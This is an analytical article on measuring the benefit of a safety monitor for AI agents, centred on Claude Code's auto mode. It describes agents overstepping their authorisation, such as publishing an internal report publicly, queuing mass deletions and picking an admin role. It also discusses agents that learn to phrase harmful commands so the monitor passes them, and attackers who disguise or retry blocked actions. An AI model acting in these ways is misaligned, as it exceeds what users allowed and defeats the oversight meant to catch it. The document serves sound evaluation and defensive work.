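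Anthropic could also compare the two versions on real work by randomising when approved applicants get access to Mythos. Those still waiting would use Fable. Because both groups had passed the same vetting, Anthropic could attribute a difference in their finished work to the safeguards. The trial could measure how much the safeguards hinder legitimate researchers, but not how much harm they prevent among people who would never pass the vetting.

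## When users, attackers and models respond to the safeguard

In the running example, random release led to an estimate that 160 of the 2,000 blocked actions would have done harm. That estimate doesn't apply to removing the monitor altogether, because doing so could change what users, attackers and the model do.

### Cases that depend on the rule

Researchers call it performative prediction when a prediction or rule changes the cases it applies to. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the mathematics. Let θ be the rule in force and D(θ) the distribution of cases that arrive under it. The methods described so far treat D as fixed.

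Let H(θ, D) be the number of harms when rule θ handles cases drawn from D. Write *m* for the monitor and 0 for no monitor. The harms without a monitor are then

H(0, D(0)) = H(0, D(*m*)) + [H(0, D(0)) − H(0, D(*m*))]

The first term is the harm that today's cases would do if nothing blocked them. Replays and random releases can estimate that harm, but they miss the extra harm from the change in the cases, which is the term in brackets. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, split the risk of a newly deployed model in the same way.

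Suppose the monitor has halved the number of harmful actions, because people have learned not to ask for certain tasks.

| | Harmful actions proposed | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| With the monitor | 209 | 49 |
| Without it | 418 | 418 |

The monitor prevents 369 harms, but a perfect replay of the blocked actions would find only 160, because nobody proposed the actions that would have caused the other 209.

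Deterrence is only one possible response. In every row of the next table, which uses invented counts, the operator sees the same month, with 160 harmful actions blocked and 49 missed. The shadow column shows how many harms the operator would have expected the monitor to prevent, based on a shadow run before enforcement, when nobody had reacted yet.

| Response to the monitor | Harmful actions without it | Shadow estimate | Random-release estimate | Harms prevented |
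|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 209 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Half of harmful attempts deterred | 418 | 320 | 160 | 369 |
| Attackers disguise 40 actions | 209 | 200 | 160 | 160 |
| Blocked attackers try four times each | 89 | 40 | 160 | 40 |
| The model takes twice as many risks | 105 | 80 | 160 | 56 |

### People who give up or go elsewhere

A study of Facebook comments gives some idea of how large deterrence can be. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) examined 412 million comments that a classifier had scored for violence and incitement. It compared people whose comments scored just above the threshold for deletion with those whose comments scored just below it. Among first-time offenders, a deletion reduced the number of comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week by 0.12 per person, from about 0.23,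 a drop of roughly half, as in the invented example. This effect remained after four weeks, but the drop in the total number of comments had faded.

In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deleting a comment also reduced rule-breaking by other participants. Blocking one case can therefore change other cases that the monitor never blocked.

Some of this may not be deterrence, because the study counts only the later comments that Facebook acted on. Someone who learned to word threats so that the classifier missed them would look the same in the data as someone who stopped making them.

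Chatbot users also react to refusals. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) relies on the fact that a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect, though one estimate suggested that refusals made another message more likely, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the request. The study measures only whether the conversation continued, so it can't distinguish a user who abandoned a dangerous plan from one who took a harmless question to a competitor.

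When harmful users give up, a shadow run and a random release both understate the safeguard's benefit. The shadow run comes closer, counting 320 of the 369 harms prevented, because it records what users do before they are deterred. It misses the other 49 because deterrence also stops some attempts that would have got past the monitor. If harmless users leave after being wrongly blocked, both methods also understate the lost work, because those users' later tasks are lost too.

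The monitor's benefit also depends on where deterred people go. If everyone deterred in the example did the same damage with an unprotected tool, the monitor would prevent 160 harms in the world rather than 369, and the estimate from the random release would be correct by luck.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can learn from being blocked how to disguise their actions. A shadow run doesn't block anything, so the monitor faces undisguised attacks and the run overstates its benefit. In the table, the monitor flags 200 harmful actions in the shadow run but stops only 160 once attackers have learned to disguise the other 40. A random release after attackers have adapted gives the correct total, because the monitor is already missing the disguised actions.

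Retries cause the opposite problem, because several blocks can prevent only one harm. In the table, 40 attackers make four attempts each, so the random release overstates the benefit fourfold. The shadow run measures the benefit correctly because each attacker's first attempt goes through.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that malicious users could also exploit a randomised experiment on moderation. If each account has a 5% chance of release, someone with 14 accounts has about an even chance that at least one is exempt. Drawing one random number per task or account doesn't prevent this if new accounts are free.

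### Models that change

An agent can react when a monitor blocks an action during a task, but a monitor can also change how the model behaves from the start. A developer might train the model to avoid actions the monitor flags, or the agent might read in its instructions that a monitor is checking its commands.

If training makes the model more careful, both methods understate the safeguard's benefit, as they do with deterred users. If the model instead learns to propose harmful commands in a form the monitor lets through, a shadow run from before the training overstates the benefit, as it does with disguised attacks. A random release after the training counts these commands as misses and gets the total right.

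The model could also become less careful. If a developer trains an agent with the monitor switched on, and the monitor stops every dangerous command before it can spoil a task, the agent learns little from its worst mistakes. In the last row of the table, the agent proposes twice as many harmful actions as it would have without the monitor. Both methods overstate the monitor's benefit, and the random release does so by nearly a factor of three.

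A trained model also keeps its learned behavior after the operator switches the monitor off, whereas deleting a sentence from the agent's instructions takes effect immediately. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the basic framework is "stateless", meaning that the same rule always produces the same distribution. That doesn't hold here, because an unmonitored model can act differently after training than before it.

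### When a successful risk score looks wrong

Suppose a hospital's model estimates that 100 patients each have a 60% risk of dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors treat all of them, and only 10 develop it. The model seems to have overstated the risk sixfold, although the treatment it prompted may have prevented 50 cases. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described this problem in 2019 in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. A model's performance appears to decline faster when the model and the treatment work well.

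Retraining on the new records can be dangerous. The next model learns that such patients have a 10% risk, so doctors stop treating them and 60 fall ill. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues warned in their reply, *Explicit causal reasoning is needed*, that high-risk patients would be classed as low risk because similar patients had been treated, and that updating a successful model makes this worse.

*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. The model predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home on that basis would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

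*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a hospital that keeps retraining this way. In the paper's model, doctors intervene more when the predicted risk is higher. If a small rise in predicted risk lowers the actual risk by more than that rise, the predictions end up alternating between two values. If the response is weak enough, the predictions settle at the risk that remains after treatment, which can be accurate but still a poor guide to who needs treatment.

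Sperrin and colleagues recommend predicting the risk if nobody intervenes. Van Geloven and colleagues ask developers to state the treatment under which each prediction holds. A monitor's developer should likewise state whether "this action has a 1% chance of harm" means the chance if the action runs or the chance with the monitor in place, because a low chance is a reason to allow the action only in the first case.

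Testing such a prediction requires overlap. In medicine, according to *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023), this means that at least some people in the data must have gone without the treatment. A fixed threshold rules out overlap because it treats every case above it the same way.

An operator may still be able to detect a monitor getting worse. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that valid monitoring is possible if the selection bias stays constant over time, because a change in measured performance then points to a real change in the model's accuracy. Attackers who adapt are likely to change that bias.

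### Retraining a monitor on what it allowed

Retraining can go wrong for blocked actions as it can for treated patients, even though a blocked action has no outcome and a treated patient has one that treatment has changed. Suppose a coding agent proposes 1,000 bulk deletions a month, of which 100 would do harm. The developer trains a monitor on a month without blocking, then has it block any kind of action that looks more than 5% likely to do harm. The monitor makes an exception for 100 deletions in folders that usually have backups. Each month, the developer retrains it on the previous month's allowed actions, without recording which folders had backups.

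| Month | Harm rate in the training data | Deletions allowed | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 2% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 10% | 100 | 2 |

In the first month's data, only 2% of bulk deletions do harm, so the new monitor allows them all. The harm returns, and the next monitor blocks bulk deletions again. Counting the blocked deletions as harmless would increase the error by lowering the apparent harm rate to 0.2%.

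AI researchers have proposed feedback loops like this one to save computing power rather than prevent harm. In *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe a small predictor that decides which steps a compute-intensive AI system should carry out and then learns from the results. They caution that the design does not replace exploration when the predictor is uncertain.

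*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* studies retraining when people respond to a model and outcomes are seen only for those it selects. In each round, a lender publishes a model, applicants react to it, and the lender accepts everyone above a threshold and learns whether they repay. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that when every outcome is visible, retraining converges to a "stable" model, one that best fits the cases its own use produces, if the loss function is well behaved and people respond weakly enough.

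That guarantee fails with selective labels. One round of retraining on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the right one as the set of possible models allows. Missing outcomes alone can cause this failure, even if applicants don't respond at all. The proof uses a deliberately crude model with one adjustable number, so it shows only that the failure is possible, not that it is typical.

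The proposed remedy keeps the rejected applicants in the training data. For each one, the lender sets a range for the probability of repayment and trains against roughly the worst case in that range. If κ is the largest error this adds in one round, and η measures how strongly each round's model depends on the last, the long-run distance from the stable model is at most

κ / (1 − η)

With η = 0.5, the limit is twice the one-round error, and with η = 0.9 it is ten times that error.

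The ranges come from similar applicants whom the lender accepted in earlier rounds. In a lending simulation with 400 rounds, the average range for rejected applicants narrowed from 0–100% to about 16–24%, and the method came closer than the other methods to retraining with every outcome visible. But it requires a limit on how fast the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants, and under a fixed threshold that limit can't be estimated from the accepted cases. The main experiments treated the limit as known, and an additional experiment estimated it from a small set of randomly accepted applicants.

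That assumption is much less plausible for attacks on a monitor. A disguised attack may differ from a harmless command by only a few characters, so the outcomes of similar commands are weak evidence about it. A stable monitor may still be a poor one, because the data it produces give no reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

### Randomising whole groups

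To measure responses, an operator has to let them happen. It can randomise whole companies, so that everyone in a company works either with the monitor or without it. If employees with the monitor stop asking for risky tasks, or warn each other about wrongful blocks, the effects show up in that company's results. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) suggest randomising hospitals or wards in the same way to test medical risk scores. They also warn that such trials are costly and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

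Group trials need more data because people in the same company behave alike. With *n* actions per company and a correlation of ρ between actions in the same company, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (*n* − 1)ρ

If the 100,000 actions come from 200 companies with 500 each, a correlation of 0.01 between actions from the same company makes the variance six times as large. The data then give the same precision as about 16,700 independent actions.

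A staggered introduction gives every company the monitor eventually, but in random order. This is easier to defend than withholding it from some companies throughout. The analysis has to compare companies within the same month, or changes caused by a new agent release could look like effects of the monitor.

An operator with too few groups can instead switch the monitor on and off for everyone by period, for example by choosing at random which weeks it is on. This captures quick reactions, but caution learned in one week may carry over into the next. Excluding the first days of each period from the analysis helps if habits fade quickly. The design won't detect deterrence that builds up over months, and attackers may wait for a week without the monitor.

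Attackers can also move between groups. Suppose each half of the companies would normally face 100 attacks, and the monitor stops 50% of attacks on the companies it protects. If attackers redirect 40 attacks from protected companies to unprotected ones, the protected half suffers 30 harms and the other half 140. Comparing the two halves would make it seem that the monitor cuts harm by 79%. If every company had the monitor, attackers would have no unprotected companies to move to, and the monitor would cut harm by 50%.

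Keeping secret which companies are protected makes it harder for attackers to move to unprotected ones, though they can find out by testing. The operator could also protect a fifth of companies in some regions and four-fifths in others, then compare total harm per region. That works only if attackers stay within a region, and online attackers have little reason to. Group trials are more reliable for measuring harm from careless employees, who rarely choose which tools their company uses.

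They also miss any effect that passes through the model's training. If all the companies use the same model, and its developer trained it on the monitor's verdicts, the model's behaviour also changes at the companies without the monitor. Measuring that effect would require comparing two versions of the model, only one of them trained on the verdicts.

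## Judging the evidence for a deployed safeguard: Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is the monitor in Claude Code. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 for users who were tired of approving every command, and started making it the default that August. File reads, searches and most edits inside the project folder run unchecked. A second language model, the classifier, first checks most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking. Its second stage reasons about the actions the first stage flags and makes the final decision. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code normally goes back to asking the user.

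The published results cover several versions of auto mode. In March the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Anthropic's current documentation lists Sonnet 5 as the default and describes rules added in later versions. The older figures are evidence about the design, but today's error rates could be higher or lower.

### Three error rates

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions. One set contained real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

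| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |

The 0.4% amounts to about 40 blocks. To count them as mistakes, someone had to decide that those 40 actions were harmless, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it did so. Such judgements are hard. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labelled the risk of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 out of 1. If 10 of the 40 blocks were correct, the false-positive rate would fall only to 0.3%, but the share of correct blocks would rise from zero to a quarter.

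The result supports the claim that auto mode rarely interrupts Anthropic's own staff. Other companies may see more needless blocks, because the classifier treats everything outside the current project as external until someone lists the company's other servers and services.

The 17% miss rate is about 9 actions out of 52. Anthropic explains that the set is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone then has to capture and label it. Employees had denied some of these actions, and others were discovered afterwards. The set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which is a form of verification bias, and the classifier may be worse at recognising those too. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and choose what the classifier reads, so the miss rate on new cases could be higher.

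The 52 cases support the claim that auto mode stops most overeager actions of the kind that people notice. But Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* later reported, without giving the sample size, that auto mode catches "roughly 83%" of overeager behaviours. A reader therefore couldn't tell that the true figure might be 70% or 91%.

The test on synthetic leaks has a much narrower interval only because examples are easy to generate. It shows that the classifier recognises most leaks of the kinds in the set, such as pushing code to an untrusted server. It provides no evidence about deletions, and a real agent's leaks may look different from the synthetic ones.

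Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new version caught about half of the previously missed attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement was not limited to the examples Apollo had shared. However, Anthropic doesn't report whether the new version also blocks more harmless actions, since the 0.4% figure is for the earlier version.

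### A harder set of requests

Independent researchers got far worse results by testing auto mode on harder cases. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with a clear intent but often an unclear scope. One was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142 (81%).

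In 51 of those misses, the agent edited a file inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check by the classifier. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did check, it blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so its blocks were no better than random on this set. Agents completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 without any permission checks.

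Ji and colleagues say their miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Both figures can be right, since a miss rate depends on the cases as well as the monitor. An operator whose users often give vague instructions about shared systems should therefore expect more misses than Anthropic's 52 cases suggest.

### Paid testers

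In Anthropic's comparison with human approval, described earlier, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands, and its published totals give the full table pairing the testers' decisions with the classifier's.

| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
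| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| All | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught 13.6%. A split of 800 to 6 is too large to be due to chance. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the idea that people stop reading the requests.

Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have rejected about 16. The testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier, which made their approval less useful as a second check.

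The study doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands. A program that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053, so the 89% should be read alongside a false-positive rate from the same sessions. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only a few, 1,053 trials are good evidence about people but weaker evidence about the range of commands the classifier can catch.

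The result supports the claim that auto mode is a better check on obviously dangerous commands than people who click through requests. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that conclusion but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11%. The study doesn't measure prevented harm, and it isn't evidence about experts who carefully review changes to their own production systems. Anthropic still recommends manual review for such high-stakes changes.

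### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's evidence about harm in real use comes from sessions that its safety pipeline flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It graded 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode as involving serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested.

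These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the pipeline flags sessions in each mode. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, both would be equally safe. But if the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report the number of flagged sessions or the total for either mode, so a reader can't rule out that different flagging rates explain the gap, or calculate a confidence interval.

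Users also choose their own mode, perhaps according to the risk. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more dangerous work, and more of them will end in harm even if manual approval is just as safe as auto mode. The comparison could also be biased the other way, because an agent that runs all night in auto mode has more chances to do damage in a single session than one that keeps stopping for approval.

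The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode is at least as safe as typical manual approval. It does not show that auto mode cuts serious harm by 62%, because the two percentages would imply that only if the sessions were alike.

### The fallacy of counting blocks

Anthropic also lists three incidents that auto mode "prevented" inside the company. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, the agent tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

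A few cases are enough to show that the agent sometimes proposes very dangerous actions and that the classifier can stop them, but not how often this happens. The damage these actions would have done is also uncertain, because the report might have contained nothing confidential and the administrative role might never have been misused. The mass shutdown is the most convincing of the three cases, since most of its effect would have been immediate.

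The weakest evidence is a count of blocks. Auto mode denied actions in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, which Anthropic cites as "real work". But if the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 checked actions, all of them harmless, has a 10% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.996²⁶). Gusto's figure could arise without any dangerous actions. The engineer Vorwerck quotes found the blocks he saw reasonable, which is better evidence than the count, though it is only one person's impression.

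To estimate how many blocks are correct, an evaluator also has to know how common dangerous actions are, which Anthropic's results don't include. The next table applies the published error rates, 17% of dangerous actions missed and 0.4% of safe actions blocked, to a million checked actions.

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
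|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

Between the last two rows, the number of blocked dangerous actions falls by 90%, but the total number of blocks falls by less than 2%, so an operator who watched only the total would hardly notice the difference.

A high share of correct blocks can be just as misleading. In the test by Ji and colleagues, more than half of the actions the classifier checked were unauthorised, so 55% of its blocks were correct even though it did no better than chance.

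If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the classifier makes about 48 needless blocks for each dangerous action it stops. That may still be worthwhile if a needless block usually leads to one retry, but it means that nearly all blocks prevent nothing dangerous.

### Cheap additions to the evidence

Checking a random sample of blocks would be the most useful addition. If reviewers examined 200 blocks and found 4 correct, the estimated share of correct blocks would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 5%. That is precise enough to distinguish a classifier whose blocks are correct 2% of the time from one whose blocks are correct 20% of the time, and it would replace the guess about how common dangerous actions are.

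Claude Code already provides a source of labels, because it lists recently blocked actions and lets the user approve them for another attempt. An approval suggests that the block was needless, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. Reviewers should therefore check a sample of the approvals too.

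They should also see what the command does, because its text may not reveal that. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a standard clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file it reads. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy and records its effects before deciding whether to keep the result.

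The test used 102 dangerous tasks and 102 safe twins, which had the same request and command, but the command ran harmless code. Without a report of the effects, the model making the decision blocked 62% of the safe twins. Asking a model to predict the effects left that figure unchanged, but a report of the observed effects cut it to 1%. These results strongly support running blocked commands on a copy instead of having reviewers guess the effects. The added delay was about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one.

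Wu and colleagues also tried auto mode on the dangerous tasks, and 63% ended in harm, compared with 7% when Caper replaced the classifier. Both setups used an OpenAI model to make the decisions, so the result concerns auto mode's design, not the classifier that Anthropic runs. The researchers had built the tasks so that the command alone doesn't reveal the harm. Like other sealed copies, Caper cuts off the network, so it can't show harm that happens outside the copy.

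To look for misses, Anthropic could sample actions that the first stage flagged and the second cleared. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a million actions would include about 81,000 of these, about 10 of them dangerous. The other 915,000 allowed actions would contain about 7 dangerous ones. A reviewer would therefore find misses about 18 times as often in the first group. This figure is rough because it relies on the first stage's miss rate on the same 52 cases. Anthropic would still need a smaller sample of the other allowed actions to estimate the total number of misses.

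Researchers could also add to the set of 52 without waiting for more accidents. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions partway through and had a language model play the user and the tools from there, steering towards a situation that might tempt the agent to overstep. In one such situation, the agent has to change a locked file. A judge model rated the continuations about as realistic as the original sessions, and in 900 runs no agent stated outright that it was being tested. The behaviour Lim and Neo looked for appeared in 1% to 94% of runs, depending on the agent and the situation.

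Collecting 500 dangerous actions this way would narrow the interval around a 17% miss rate to about 14% to 21%. The evaluator would still choose the mix of situations, so they should report the result for each situation separately.

Anthropic missed an opportunity to measure harm in real use when it changed the default. It could have first made auto mode the default for a random half of accounts, then graded a random sample of sessions from each half. Comparing the two halves, regardless of which mode people went on to use, would have avoided bias from both flagging and users' choices. It would have measured the effect of changing the default, which was the decision Anthropic was making.

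### Keep, loosen or remove

A decision also requires a view on how bad the two kinds of error are. In the running example, random release led to an estimate that the monitor's 2,000 blocks stop 160 harmful actions and 1,840 harmless ones. Let *h* be the number of harmful actions blocked, *L* the average loss from a harm and *c* the cost of a needless block. Keeping the monitor is better than removing it if

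*h* × *L* > (2,000 − *h*) × *c*

which means that *L*/*c* has to exceed (2,000 − *h*)/*h*. With *h* = 160, the monitor breaks even if one harm costs 11.5 times as much as a needless block. Across the interval for *h*, from 82 to 300, the break-even ratio runs from about 23 down to about 6. As with the break-even rule for stopping robots, the answer depends on what a false alarm costs, but here the benefit is the harm avoided.

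Suppose a needless block delays the agent by two minutes while it finds another way. The monitor is then worth keeping if the average harm is worse than losing 23 minutes, or 47 minutes on the most pessimistic estimate. Harm in the running example means destroying or disclosing something that the owner can't restore within a day, which is almost certainly worse than that. The operator should keep the monitor even though 92% of its blocks are needless, and a more precise estimate of *h* would not change the decision. If each needless block instead ended a task worth two hours, the break-even point would be 23 hours, with a range of about 11 to 47. Then it could be worth releasing more blocked actions to narrow the range.

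The operator can also loosen the monitor by raising its threshold. Suppose 1,500 of the blocked actions have borderline scores and include 40 of the 160 harmful ones. The other 500 have high scores and include the remaining 120.

| Option | Harms prevented | Needless blocks | Best choice if one harm costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the monitor | 0 | 0 | fewer than 3.2 needless blocks |
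| Block only high scores | 120 | 380 | 3.2 to 36.5 needless blocks |
| Keep the current threshold | 160 | 1,840 | more than 36.5 needless blocks |

The ratio of 36.5 comes from the borderline actions alone, where the monitor blocks 1,460 harmless actions to stop 40 harmful ones. If one harm is as bad as 20 needless blocks, keeping the monitor is better than removing it, but loosening it is better still. An operator who calculated only the overall ratio of 11.5 would keep a threshold that is too strict.

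Auto mode's published error rates allow a rough version of the same calculation. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and each needless block takes two minutes to retry, needless blocks add about an hour and a half of retries for each dangerous action stopped. If only one dangerous action in five would do harm, that rises to about eight hours for each harm prevented. Compared with running the agent unchecked, that delay is well worth accepting to protect a production database, but not a disposable copy of a project where the worst outcome is starting again.
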